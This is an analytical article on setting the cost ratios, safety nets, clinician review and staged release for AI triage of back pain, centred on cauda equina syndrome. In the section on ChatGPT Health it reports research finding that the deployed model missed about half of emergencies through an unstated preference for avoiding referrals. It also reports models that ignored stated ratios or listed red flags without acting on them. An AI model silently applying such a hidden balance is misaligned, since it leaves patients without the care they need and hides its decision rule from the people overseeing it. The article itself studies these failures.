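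Yet the Australian list of Stuart, Burnett and Webster calls for emergency referral as soon as altered feeling reaches the groin. If the risk were only 0.17%, that advice would treat one miss as worse than 600 needless trips to an emergency department. This could be reasonable from the patient's side, since 600 frightening days add up to less than two years and incontinence can last for decades. But the hospital has to staff all 600 visits, and some missed patients would recover anyway. More likely, the people who write such guidelines believe the risk is far higher.

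They may well be right, because the likelihood ratio comes from hospital patients already under the care of orthopaedic surgeons, 15.5% of whom had compressed nerves. Of the 30 patients with altered feeling in the saddle area, 11 (37%) had compression. Escalating such patients there was worthwhile if a miss was more than 1.7 times as harmful as an unnecessary escalation.

The threshold depends heavily on the share of people without the syndrome who report numbness. It was 13% in the hospital, where severe pain and other illnesses make the symptom harder to interpret. If it were 1% among ordinary users of a triage app, the likelihood ratio would be 27, the risk after a "yes" about 2%, and the break-even ratio about 46 instead of 600. Developers could measure this share cheaply because they would need only ordinary users with back pain, not rare cases.

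No single ratio works for every serious cause. If 600 were the right ratio for cancer too, the system would have to escalate everyone with back pain, because the 0.5% base rate of cancer is above the 0.17% threshold that ratio implies.

### Which part failed in ChatGPT Health

Yamin and colleagues used this framework to investigate why OpenAI's health service had sent so few emergencies to hospital in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. They gave the same vignettes to six language models at three reasoning settings. For each vignette, the model estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, decided yes or no. The researchers then worked out which threshold, and so which cost ratio, best explained each model's decisions given its own estimates.

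The models ranked the patients well. On the 576 case variants with a clear answer, 64 of them emergencies, the area under the curve was between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Their decisions differed much more. The deployed service had caught 48% of the emergencies with a false alarm rate of about 10%, while the other models caught 94% to 100% with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how common emergencies are. The least favourable figures for the other models are 94% of emergencies caught and a false alarm rate of 28%. Switching to a model with those figures would add about three false alarms for each extra emergency caught in the test, where one case in nine was an emergency. Among real users, with perhaps one emergency in 100, it would add about 39. A threshold that looks best on a test set with a high share of emergencies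 can therefore be far too low in real use, unless the testers reweight the cases to match the real mix.

The researchers also told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary visit. When told it was 5 or 10 times worse, GPT-5-mini, the small model behind the service, sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital without any increase in unnecessary referrals. When the researchers counted borderline cases as emergencies too, the gain was roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. They conclude that much of the service's under-triage came from an unstated preference for avoiding referrals rather than from poor medical knowledge.

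They caution that a preference does not explain the whole gap, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. They also could not test the service itself, because that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards. GPT-5-mini is therefore only a stand-in, although its decisions agreed with the published ones more closely than any other model's did.

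The evidence that the models rank cases well is also weaker than it looks, because the 64 emergencies are variants of only four vignettes, none of them about back pain. Most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so the true share of emergencies among cases rated at 10% could be quite different. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could avoid this problem by choosing the cut-off that works best on a modest sample of its own reviewed cases. That is reasonable for common emergencies, but for cauda equina syndrome the system would have to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, and a modest sample would probably not contain a single case.

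#### Do models follow a stated ratio?

Yamin and colleagues found that the larger GPT and DeepSeek models generally followed the stated ratio closely when they could reason before answering. The smallest models barely responded to the ratio when they answered without reasoning. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 100. That was the highest ratio tested, well below the 600 calculated for saddle numbness.

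Liu and colleagues had much worse results with four older open models. They gave each model 768 patient records from a diabetes dataset and asked it to label each patient's risk high or low. They tested 11 ratios for how serious a miss was relative to a false alarm, and three wordings of the instruction. A model that followed the instruction should have labeled more patients high as the ratio rose. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test, both of them larger models with the original wording. When one of those models was told that a missed diagnosis was a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert", it became less likely to answer "high" as the number rose.

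These models could not reason before answering, which may explain much of the difference. Still, given this result, evaluators should test several wordings and ratios before they trust an instruction. It is safer to have the model report a probability and let ordinary software apply the threshold, because the threshold then stays the same however a patient phrases the question.

A model that isn't told how much worse a miss is than a false alarm still strikes some balance between the two. Without that ratio, the four models in Liu and colleagues' study caught 88% to 98% of the patients who had or would develop diabetes, but raised false alarms on 51% to 72% of the others. ChatGPT Health erred in the opposite direction, and neither developers nor doctors had visibly chosen either balance. The balance may also shift with the prompt. Gökmen and colleagues found three times as many misses when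 the same model wrote for patients as when it wrote for surgeons, which could be a change in its threshold rather than its knowledge.

### What unnecessary escalations cost

The simplest way to avoid misses is to escalate everyone with any red flag. In the Sydney cohort, 80.4% of patients had at least one, so a service with 100,000 back-pain patients would escalate about 80,000 of them. That is ten times as many people as English doctors suspect of having cauda equina syndrome in a year.

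Compared with the Sydney clinicians, the any-flag rule would have found at most six more serious cases and raised 925 more false alarms, or at least 154 for each extra case. The rule is better than the clinicians' judgement only if missing a serious case is more than 154 times as bad as a false alarm. That is hard to defend, because most of the serious cases in Sydney were fractures.

An extra escalation does little harm while the scanner has free slots and a great deal once it has none, so the right threshold is higher for a full hospital than for a quiet one. Suppose a hospital can do 20 emergency spine scans a day and receives 15 requests, and a new triage app raises the requests to 25. Five patients a day would go unscanned. After a week 35 would be waiting, which is almost two days' work for the scanner and far beyond the four-hour limit in British guidance. Doctors would try to scan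 the worst cases first, but they would have to identify them from the same weak symptoms.

Crowding also harms people who do not have back pain. Magnusson and colleagues cite studies that link crowded emergency departments to higher short-term mortality, and they treat sending everyone to hospital as a safety risk in itself.

Escalation also burdens patients. Gökmen and colleagues mention anxiety and wasted visits. *What Is the Acceptable Miss Rate for a Major Adverse Cardiac Event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) lists harms that can follow needless admission for chest pain, including hospital infections, falls, and procedures prompted by false-positive tests. Back-pain scans carry a similar risk because they show unrelated abnormalities.

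Users may also stop following the advice if false alarms are common. Suppose 100 people with cauda equina syndrome use a system that escalates 90 of them, and 80% of those go to hospital, so 72 arrive. A lower threshold raises the number escalated to 95, but the added false alarms mean that only 70% go, so 66 or 67 arrive. These figures are invented, but a more sensitive system could help fewer people in this way, and a test that counts only the system's decisions would still rank it higher.

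A cheaper form of escalation, such as a phone call from a nurse, can have a lower threshold. Suppose a call costs a twentieth as much as an emergency visit. Someone who would accept 100 unnecessary visits to catch one ill patient would then accept 2,000 unnecessary calls, and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.05%. A patient with a numb groin and a risk of 0.17% would get a call, and would go to hospital if the nurse's questions raised the risk above 1%. This works only if the call comes within hours and the nurse recognises most of the ill patients.

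### Miss rates that emergency medicine tolerates

Doctors have argued for years about how much risk is acceptable when sending someone home with chest pain. In 2018 the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) adopted a policy that accepts a 1% to 2% risk of a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack or death, within 30 days. ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2018) explains that most emergency doctors aim for less than 1%, but that below 2% more testing may do more harm than the disease. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department* calls this 2% point the test threshold and attributes the estimate to Kline and colleagues. The policy also gives doctors a tool, the HEART score, which combines history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and a blood test. According to ACEP's *Non–ST-Elevation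 Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a low score predicts a miss rate of 0% to 2%.

Many doctors do not accept the policy. Samuels and colleagues surveyed 126 people at an emergency-medicine conference in 2021. Only 31% were comfortable with a risk of 1% to 2%, and half would accept only 0.01% to 0.1%. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 313 Dutch general practitioners about the same dilemma. The formula converts all these answers into approximate cost ratios.

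| Who | What they accept | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ACEP policy | 1% to 2% risk | 50 to 100 |
| Half of the clinicians in Samuels and colleagues' survey | 0.01% to 0.1% risk | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 70% of the Dutch general practitioners | 0.1% to 1% risk | 100 to 1,000 |
| 75% of the Dutch general practitioners | At most 50 unnecessary referrals per case | about 50 or less |

The last two rows come from the same doctors, and they conflict. Harskamp and colleagues say that general practitioners could get the miss rate below 1% only by referring virtually every patient, and that a limit of 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals per case means missing 1% to 5%. A panel of clinicians asked only for a tolerable miss rate will therefore probably choose one that requires more unnecessary referrals than they would accept.

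Magnusson and colleagues report that, for trauma care, the American College of Surgeons recommended under-triage below 5% and accepted over-triage of 25% to 35%. Hospitals seldom meet the under-triage limit. Hønsi and colleagues found 15% under-triage in Tromsø, even though 81% of the trauma-team calls were for patients without severe injuries. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* records 24% under-triage for the country in 2023. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* pooled seven studies and found 52% under-triage, and none of the seven met the limit. The 5% limit is therefore a target, and a triage system that exceeds it may still be better than current practice.

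Precedents also use different denominators. The chest-pain figures are risks per patient sent home, while the trauma figures are usually shares of the severely injured. Even within trauma care, *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* reports that the American and Swedish definitions use different denominators. Cauda equina syndrome is so rare that a system that misses every case could still meet a "2% standard" borrowed from chest pain.

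A limit on missed cases per patient sent home also means different things in different settings. In *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022) combined data on 35,248 patients with suspected blood clots in the lung. One checklist for ruling out a clot missed one in 1.1% of the patients it cleared when people had come to the emergency department on their own, but in 6.0% when another doctor had referred them. The rate was higher in the referred group because clots were about three times as common there, not because the checklist was worse at detecting them. Its sensitivity was about 98% in that group and 96% in the other.

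### Who should choose the ratio

Clinicians know what a missed patient goes through, but their answers in these surveys differ by a factor of 100 or more. Fear of lawsuits may raise their ratios. Samuels and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of physicians believe doctors order extra tests for that reason.

Patients bear the harm of a miss and much of the burden of a false alarm. ACEP Now suggests that patients may accept more risk than their doctors do. Harskamp and colleagues did not consult patients because they considered patients' input irrelevant to a survey of doctors' attitudes, but they concluded that the acceptable balance needs discussion outside medicine too. However, a patient deciding alone has no reason to consider how an extra scan delays the next person in the queue.

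Payers and hospitals see the queue, but they also save money when fewer people come. One emergency doctor replied to the ACEP Now article that physicians should aim for no misses at all, and asked whether a 2% target served patients or insurance companies. Regulators have less of this conflict of interest and could limit both kinds of error, as the surgeons' college did. But a single national limit would suit some hospitals badly. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models for primary care in Nigeria, accounts for such differences by scoring with three sets of penalties. One set, for places where referral is easy, gives a penalty of 50 for treating an emergency locally. Another, for places where hospitals are nearly full, gives a penalty of 8 for sending a minor case for immediate referral.

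One sensible arrangement would be for the health service that runs the triage system to choose a ratio for each condition, together with patients and the hospitals that receive them, and publish it. A regulator could then require the developer to show that the system operates at that ratio. When patients use a general chatbot at home, no health service sets the ratio, so the developer does, whether or not it means to. Yamin and colleagues recommend that such a system ask for the user's priorities or apply a stated default that favours safety.

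Evaluators can help by reporting sensitivity and false alarms at several thresholds instead of one. Hospitals can then use the same test results to choose different thresholds, depending on whether they have a scanner available.

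## Designing the safety net for missed cases

Unless a triage system escalates every patient, it will reassure some who have a serious cause for their back pain. How many of them suffer lasting harm depends on the safety net, meaning everything that can still catch a missed case in time. This includes take-home advice about warning signs, later symptom checks, and review by a clinician.

### Safety netting in general practice

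General practitioners finish most consultations without a definite diagnosis. In 1987 Roger Neighbour described a way to do this safely, which he called safety netting. After reaching a provisional diagnosis, doctors ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. They use the answers to advise the patient, who has to watch for signs that the diagnosis is wrong.

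Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, reviewed 95 documents to find out what makes such advice effective. They conclude that doctors should tell patients what remains uncertain, which changes should worry them, how soon to act and where to go, and should give their reasons. In research on late cancer diagnoses, patients described feeling dismissed at earlier visits when the GP had not explained what else might be wrong or what to do if the symptom persisted. Only 2 of the review's 64 research articles were randomised trials, and 36 were qualitative studies, so the review is a better guide to what patients find clear than to how many illnesses the advice catches.

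Finucane and colleagues recommend much the same advice for back pain, and they follow one woman through four stages to show when to give it.

| Her symptoms | What the clinician should do |
|---|---|
| Back pain only | Start treatment |
| Pain below one knee, now starting in the other leg, with no numbness or bladder trouble | Agree a plan for what she will do if she gets worse, and write it down |
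| Worsening pain in both legs, and one episode of incontinence four weeks ago | Arrange an urgent MRI scan, and agree the same kind of plan |
| The same, with a week of numbness on one side of the vagina | Send her for an emergency MRI scan |

Advice matters most at the second stage, when a triage system might reasonably leave her at home. A suitable message would be: "Your pain most likely comes from an irritated nerve, but pressure on the nerves to your bladder can start this way. If you go numb between your legs, or have trouble starting or holding urine, go to an emergency department straight away, even at night."

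### How much harm remains

The earlier formula gave the misses per 100,000 users as the base rate b times the share of ill patients missed, 1 − s, times 100,000. Let c be the share of missed patients whom the safety net catches in time. The net fails for the other 1 − c, so

cases left per 100,000 users = b × (1 − s) × (1 − c) × 100,000.

Suppose 80 of 100,000 users have cauda equina syndrome, the system escalates 80% of them, and the safety net catches half of the rest. The system misses 16 people and the net catches 8 of them, so 8 are still missed. The table shows how that number changes when the system or the net improves.

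| Sensitivity | No net | Net catches 50% | Net catches 75% | Net catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

Improving the safety net so that it catches 75% of missed cases instead of 50% prevents as many bad outcomes as raising sensitivity from 80% to 90%. It may also be cheaper, because greater sensitivity usually means more unnecessary escalations. Developers should report sensitivity (s) and the safety net's catch rate (c) separately. Otherwise, a company could count the 8 rescued patients as detected and claim 90% sensitivity for a system that wrongly reassured 16 of 80 patients.

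The formula is correct only if c applies to the patients the system missed. A net that catches 90% of all people with cauda equina syndrome may catch a much smaller share of those 16, because it may miss them for the same reasons the system did.

### Why the net often fails for the same patients

The same model could question every reassured patient again the next day. If their symptoms had not changed and the model's errors were random, it would catch 80% of the 16 missed patients and miss about 3 again.

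Real patients differ in how easy they are to recognise. Suppose 60 of the 80 describe their symptoms clearly, and the model catches 95% of them. The other 20 are vague or embarrassed, and it catches 35%. It catches 57 + 7 = 64 of the 80, so sensitivity is still 80%. But 13 of the 16 missed patients are in the vague group. The recheck catches 95% of the 3 clear cases and 35% of the 13 vague ones, so it finds about 7 of the 16 and misses about 9.

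In general, if two checks have the same chance of catching any given patient, the share of patients that both miss is

(1 − s)² + V,

where V is the variance of that chance across patients. Here (1 − s)² is 0.04 and V is 0.0675, which gives 10.75% of the 80 patients, or 8.6. The two checks are independent only when V is zero, meaning that every patient is equally easy to catch. At the other extreme, a tool that always gives the same answer to the same symptoms will miss all 16 again. The rule-based tool that Heerschap and colleagues tested was that consistent on repeated vignettes.

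Repeated checks by doctors can also all miss the same case. *The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)* cites a study of 3,298 British patients whose cancer was found in an emergency, 41% of whom had seen a GP at least three times in the preceding weeks and months. Some of those visits may have been about something else, but many of these patients went back to a doctor and still left without a cancer diagnosis.

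A second check is useful if it adds information or judges the existing information differently. Which of these is needed depends on why the system missed the patient.

| Why the system missed the patient | What can catch the patient | What will probably repeat the miss |
|---|---|---|
| The patient reported numbness and the model discounted it | A fixed rule, or a clinician who reads the answers | The same model, given the same answers |
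| The system never asked about numbness | A warning card, or a recheck with set questions | A clinician who reads only the conversation |
| The patient misunderstood the question or was too embarrassed to answer | A phone call from a nurse | The same question, repeated |
| The numbness had not started | A warning card, or a recheck soon enough afterwards | Any review on the same day |

Rechecking a patient with the same model that did the triage can still help when a symptom starts later. Srirag and colleagues found that language models held to their first impression of a patient as more information arrived, so a recheck that continues the earlier conversation may repeat its mistakes. A safer design is to ask the questions again in a new conversation and compare the two sets of answers only afterwards.

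### Warning text and cards

Software can easily give warning text to everyone, whereas doctors often omit it. Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, studied recordings of 96 calls between patients and GPs in south-west England. The GPs gave safety-netting advice in 58 calls (60%), and the patient received something in writing in only four. Of 93 pieces of advice, 60 had no time frame, and 33 named no particular symptom, as in "come back if it gets worse". *Safety netting advice for respiratory tract infections in out-of-hours primary care* describes a similar pattern in 77 consultations, of which 18 included no advice and 33 included only partial advice.

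An app can correct all these omissions, but patients still have to remember the advice. Edwards and colleagues asked patients afterwards whether the doctor had told them what to do if they did not improve. Of 55 patients who had received such advice, 38 (69%) said yes. So did 13 of 35 patients (37%) who had received none. If 37% of patients who don't remember any advice would still say yes, then the share r of advised patients who remembered it satisfies r + 0.37 × (1 − r) = 0.69, so r is about 51%. That estimate is rough, because the groups were small and some patients may have been thinking of an appointment the GP had booked.

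Patients remember advice less well when they are given more instructions. Selic, Svab and colleagues (2011), in *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?*, followed 250 patients of a Slovenian family practice, who returned after 47 days on average. The odds of poor recall were about 26 times as high after three instructions and 57 times as high after four. The confidence intervals are very wide (3 to 215 and 6 to 546), but the direction is plausible. If an app warned about all four serious causes at once, with several symptoms for each, patients would probably overlook or forget the numb groin. Cauda equina symptoms should come first, and the rest can go in a later message.

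The trials of written advice do not show whether it catches serious illness. *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) combined 30 studies, mostly randomised, that compared kinds of advice to parents. The main outcomes were antibiotic use, return visits, knowledge and satisfaction. Paper advice reduced the odds of a return visit by 26%. Videos, websites and spoken advice improved parents' knowledge, while paper did not clearly do so. Fewer return visits are good only if the children who stayed home were well, and the 26% figure does not show whether some were getting worse.

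Finucane and colleagues recommend cards the size of a credit card that name the symptoms of cauda equina syndrome. A card suits this condition because a specific list can help patients connect a numb groin with their back pain days after the assessment. Patients can also show the card to a receptionist instead of describing the symptom aloud. The recommendation rests on expert opinion. Evidence on safety-netting advice for muscle and joint conditions in general is still thin, and *Health care professionals' communication of safety-netting advice to patients with musculoskeletal conditions* is a plan for mapping it.

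Cards fail when the patient cannot tell whether a symptom is new. *Physiotherapist's Management of Suspected Cauda Equina Syndrome in the United Kingdom* (Tyer, Livadas and Hogg, 2026) includes a survey with three realistic cases. One patient had had altered feeling in the area since a tear in childbirth, and another had been numb on one side since a hernia operation. A card that says "new numbness" may reassure both patients. Adding "or numbness that has changed or spread" would help a little.

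### Scheduled automated rechecks

An automated recheck contacts patients at set times, so they don't have to remember anything. In a 30-day programme at the University of Pennsylvania, people who had just left hospital received texts asking whether they needed help, and their doctor's practice phoned those who said yes. The pilot study, *Evaluation of an Automated Text Message–Based Program*, found 41% lower odds of emergency visits or readmission within 30 days. A larger randomised trial did not repeat the result, according to *Patient Interaction Phenotypes With an Automated SMS Text Message–Based Program* (Profka, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

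The pilot gives a reason to contact patients instead of waiting to hear from them. Of 301 requests for help, 260 (86%) came in reply to a scheduled text, and patients made the other 41 unprompted. Some of the patients who replied would presumably have got in touch without a text.

Reply rates depend on how researchers count. In the larger trial, 2,352 patients were due to receive the texts, and 1,731 (74%) replied at least once. Profka and colleagues grouped those 1,731 by how they used the service.

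| Group | Patients | Check-in texts answered | Replies that caused an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 1,029 | 92% | 5% |
| People who seldom replied | 515 | 35% | 4% |
| People who struggled with the format | 170 | 39% | 41% |
| People who asked for help often | 17 | 82% | 19% |

Patients answered only about half of the texts, assuming that each patient received the same number and counting the 621 who never replied as having answered none. The software accepted only "yes", "no" or a one-letter version of either, and replied to anything else with a message that it did not understand. A patient who typed "can't feel it when I wipe" would have received that message. The people who struggled with the format were older on average. A back-pain service therefore needs software or a person to read free text.

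Texts still reach more people than staff phone calls. In *Association of Automated Text Messaging With Patient Response Rate After Same-Day Surgery*, 85% of patients replied to texts and 49% to calls.

Automated phone calls can ask more detailed questions. Dora, a system in use in the NHS, phones people a few weeks after cataract surgery and asks about symptoms such as pain and flashing lights. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* reports that Dora identified 94% of the patients who needed further care and correctly cleared 86% of the others. Similar accuracy would produce many false alarms for back pain. The triage system in the example, with 80% specificity, would reassure about 80,000 of its 100,000 users, including 16 with cauda equina syndrome. One round of calls would find 15 of the 16 but also flag about 11,200 people without the syndrome, or about 750 for each case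 found. In a Dutch trial, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, Dora cleared only 41% of patients, so most still needed a call from a clinician.

### Fixed rules that override the model

A fixed rule takes a decision away from the model. For example, it might send any patient who reports new numbness in the groin to an emergency department, whatever the model concludes. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes a version of Dora that works this way. A language model holds the conversation in the patient's own language, but a fixed algorithm sorts patients into "pass" and "fail", and clinicians review the result. The language model can still mishear a patient or skip a question, but it cannot overrule the algorithm when a patient gives an alarming answer.

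A rule would also help models like those Srirag and colleagues tested, which could list a patient's red flags but did not act on them, because the rule would act on the list.

Rules should only be able to make the advice more urgent. Heerschap and colleagues' tool with written rules under-triaged more of the most urgent patients than their tool without them, so rules that can also lower the urgency may do harm. Rules don't help patients who never report the symptom they check for, and most people with compressed nerves in Raison and colleagues' study had no numbness in the saddle area. The rules would also add between about 1,000 and 13,000 escalations per 100,000 users at the two rates of numbness considered earlier.

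### Clinician review

A clinician can review every reassured patient, only those the model classified with low confidence, or a random sample. The table assumes 80,000 reassured patients, 16 of them with cauda equina syndrome, and three minutes per review.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Missed patients among them | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reassured patients | 80,000 | 16 | 4,000 hours |
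| The 5% with the lowest model confidence, if confidence is uninformative | 4,000 | about 1 | 200 hours |
| A random 5% | 4,000 | about 1 | 200 hours |

Reviewing everyone would occupy between two and three full-time clinicians. Reviewing only the cases where the model is unsure takes less time, but it works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested were not less confident when they were wrong. A service could instead choose cases by symptom, such as everyone with pain in both legs. A random sample can be used to measure the miss rate, but it is far too small to protect patients.

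Even a full review catches only the patients whom the reviewers recognise, and Tyer and colleagues' survey shows how much clinicians differ. They gave three cases to 216 British physiotherapists and asked whether each patient should go to an emergency department for suspected cauda equina syndrome. For the three cases, 58%, 31% and 63% said yes. Two physiotherapists picked at random would disagree about the first case 49% of the time. The researchers wrote the cases to be unclear, so clinicians would agree more often about ordinary patients, but the patients a triage system misses are likely to be unclear too.

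The wording of the question also affected the answers. Only 125 physiotherapists said that the first case warranted emergency referral, but 186 included "attend A&E today" in their plan for the patient. A service that uses reviewers should therefore give them definite options, such as "now", "today" or "this week", and write down which symptoms require which answer.

#### Reviewers who defer to the machine

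People who supervise an automated system tend to accept its answer even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Triage review encourages this bias because the system is nearly always right about the patients it does not flag. In the example, a reviewer would read about 5,000 records for each missed case of cauda equina syndrome. At 100 records a day, the reviewer would come across one missed case every ten weeks.

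A reviewer who recognised 60% of the 16 missed patients when working alone would catch nearly 10. If the reviewer saw the machine's advice first and simply accepted it half the time, the number would fall to about 5, and the service would still pay for 4,000 hours of review.

A previous all-clear from a human has a similar effect. The woman in Tyer and colleagues' first case had already been to an emergency department, where staff examined her, scanned her bladder and told her things were normal. Physiotherapists gave recent attendance at an emergency department as one of their main reasons for not referring patients. Yet this woman had pain in both legs and new trouble holding urine, and her condition could have worsened since the examination.

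Services can reduce deference by hiding the machine's advice until the reviewer has recorded a decision. They should also show the reviewer the patient's own answers, not the model's summary, which may leave out the detail that the model overlooked. When the two decisions differ, the more urgent one can stand until somebody has spoken to the patient. These steps take longer and send more people to hospital, but a reviewer who reads the machine's advice first provides little independent check.

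### An easy route back to a person

A patient who is still worried after a reassuring answer needs a quick way to reach someone who can overrule it. This is the only safeguard that can catch a patient whose illness fits none of the questions or rules, and it relies on the patient's own sense that something is wrong, which no record contains. In the Pennsylvania programme, patients could text "Call" at any time. Only 17 were in the group that often asked for help, but 6 of them were back in hospital within a week, compared with about 4% of regular users. Repeated requests for help should therefore raise a patient's urgency, whatever the symptoms.

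The route fails when patients do not use it. Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that during the pandemic some people were reluctant to "bother" the doctor, and that booking a follow-up in advance helped them. It also fails if the patient reaches the same chatbot, or a nurse who reads out the "low risk" result on the screen. Staff who answer these calls should have the authority to send a patient to hospital without repeating the triage questions. A tool with no staff to talk to, like a general chatbot used at home, has to send worried patients to a local service and cannot check that they arrive.

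### Matching the net to the speed of harm

A safety net has to act before harm occurs. If a symptom can start at any time, the average wait for the next check is half the interval between checks. That is seven days with checks every two weeks and 12 hours with daily texts. If patients answer only half of the daily texts, at random, the average rises to 36 hours. The Pennsylvania practices then had one business day to phone back, so a patient who reported a problem on Friday evening might have waited until Monday.

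| Condition | Useful net | Net that comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Cauda equina syndrome | A card that sends the patient straight to hospital, an override rule, a nurse available day and night | A recheck in two weeks, or a call back on the next working day |
| Spinal infection | Rechecks every two or three days that ask whether the pain is steadily worsening, not only about fever | A routine appointment in a month |
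| Cancer | A recheck at two weeks, with a scan or blood tests if the pain persists | Advice to return "if it gets worse", with no date |
| Stable fracture | A routine appointment and a check of bone strength | Little, apart from no follow-up at all |

For cauda equina syndrome, an automated recheck can only supplement the card, because even daily texts can leave a delay of a day or more. A patient can lose bladder function on the third day and receive the diagnosis on the eighteenth, so the median of 18 days to diagnosis that Rhon and colleagues found doesn't show that a recheck at two weeks is soon enough.

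For cancer, a slower safety net can work well if somebody keeps track of the patient. The Health Research Authority's *CASNET2* summary describes a trial of software that let staff at 52 English GP surgeries record which patients needed follow-up for possible cancer, and then reminded them. Across 9,803 cancers, the average time from the first recorded symptom to referral was 42 days shorter after the surgeries turned the software on, and the time to diagnosis was 25 days shorter.

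That is the strongest evidence for any of these nets, but it has weaknesses. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an electronic safety netting system to help GPs follow up patients* (2019), shows that surgeries joined between November 2019 and August 2021, so the pandemic may have distorted a before-and-after comparison. However, researchers turned the tool on in groups of surgeries at different times, in random order, so an analysis can separate the tool's effect from the trend over time. The summary does not report uncertainty intervals or whether patients lived longer. Diagnosis also came forward by less than referral did, so patients lost some of the gain after referral.

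### Testing the net

Evaluators cannot test a safety net by counting the patients it fails, because those failures, like missed cases, are too rare. *How does safety netting for lung cancer symptoms help patients to reconsult* argues that missed cancers are too rare to serve as a measure of quality, and recommends measuring delays in returning to the doctor and missed tests instead. Evaluators of a triage system can likewise test each step of its safety net separately.

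To test whether reassured patients remember the advice, testers can phone a random sample of them two days later and ask, "What would make you go to hospital tonight?" An answer counts only if the patient names numbness or bladder trouble without a prompt. Asking whether they received advice is nearly useless, because many of Edwards and colleagues' patients remembered advice that nobody had given. A few hundred calls are enough, since every user can take part, not only those with a rare disease.

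The denominator for the reply rate should be everyone who was due a message, including people with a wrong number and people who never replied. Testers should report the rate by age and language, and the share of patients who miss two checks in a row. A service also needs a rule for patients who stop replying. For example, somebody should phone if the patient has pain in both legs.

**Time from a new symptom to care.** Testers can pose as patients who report a numb groin at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long a person takes to respond. Testers can also ask people who went to hospital with suspected cauda equina syndrome when the symptom began, when they sought care and what prompted them. A hospital can collect suspected cases far more quickly than confirmed ones.

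The times and rates combine into an estimate of c. Suppose that 80% of missed patients notice the change, 70% of those remember the advice, 80% of those go to hospital in time, and staff there recognise 90% of those cases. Then c is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 40%, although no single step looks bad. The estimate is too high if missed patients do worse at each step than the people tested.

**Planted cases for reviewers.** Testers can add records of patients the system missed to the reviewers' queue without marking them. By the rule of three, a team that catches all 59 of 59 planted cases probably catches at least 95% of cases of that kind. Testers can also use planted cases to measure how much reviewers defer to the machine. Suppose they plant 100 cases and show the machine's reassuring advice with a random half of them. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 without the advice and 35 of 50 with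 it, deference lowers the catch rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 35.

Planting cases also affects how alert reviewers are. Someone who sees a serious case every 100 records will stay more alert than someone who sees one every 5,000, so a single week of testing will overstate the team's usual performance. Services should plant cases continuously, at a steady rate, and tell reviewers that they do. Test conditions then match ordinary work, and the extra alertness benefits real patients too. Somebody must remove each planted case before it triggers an ambulance or takes a scanner slot.

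## Monitoring misses after release

Planted cases and test calls show how well each part of a service works, but evaluators cannot count the patients it misses until people use it. Few developers can follow enough ordinary patients before release to support a claim about a condition as rare as cauda equina syndrome. Testing against registers of confirmed cases is quicker, but only real use shows how people answer the questions when they are in pain and whether they act on the advice.

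Some patients will therefore be at risk while evaluators are still collecting evidence. Releasing the system in stages keeps that risk small, provided the service sets criteria in advance for starting each stage and for reversing it.

### Four stages of release

Release begins with silent running, in which patients answer the system's questions and then see a clinician as usual. The system records its advice but shows it to neither of them, so a wrong answer harms nobody. Evaluators then search 90 days of hospital records for every patient. The system doesn't influence who gets a scan, which removes one source of verification bias, but the clinician's decision still does.

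A national service could test a new system on many cases by running it silently beside the existing one. If 2% of the 15 million calls a year on NHS Pathways concerned back pain, the new system would assess 300,000 such patients annually, including 45 to 240 with cauda equina syndrome. A small company's silent run might include one case or none, so the company would have to estimate sensitivity from registers and use the silent run to count false alarms. It could also read every record in which the system reassured someone whom the clinician sent to hospital.

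The next stage is release with full review, in which a clinician checks each reassuring answer before the patient relies on it. In sampled review, clinicians check a random share of these answers, plus all those given to certain groups, such as patients with pain in both legs. Wider autonomy means less review, or use in new regions, age groups and medical conditions. The table gives one defensible set of requirements for back pain.

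| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | What should send the service back a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Good results on confirmed cases and scripted patients | Misses that share a cause, which call for a redesign |
| Full review | 59 of 59 confirmed cases caught, or 92 of 93, and a number of false alarms that local hospitals can absorb | A patient who reported numbness or bladder trouble and got reassurance |
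| Sampled review | Reviewers seldom overturn the advice, they do catch planted cases, and linked hospital records show no more misses than expected | An alarm from the monitoring rule, or a breakdown in the supply of hospital records |
| Wider autonomy | Enough linked cases to detect a fall in sensitivity within months | Any of the above, or a new version of the system |

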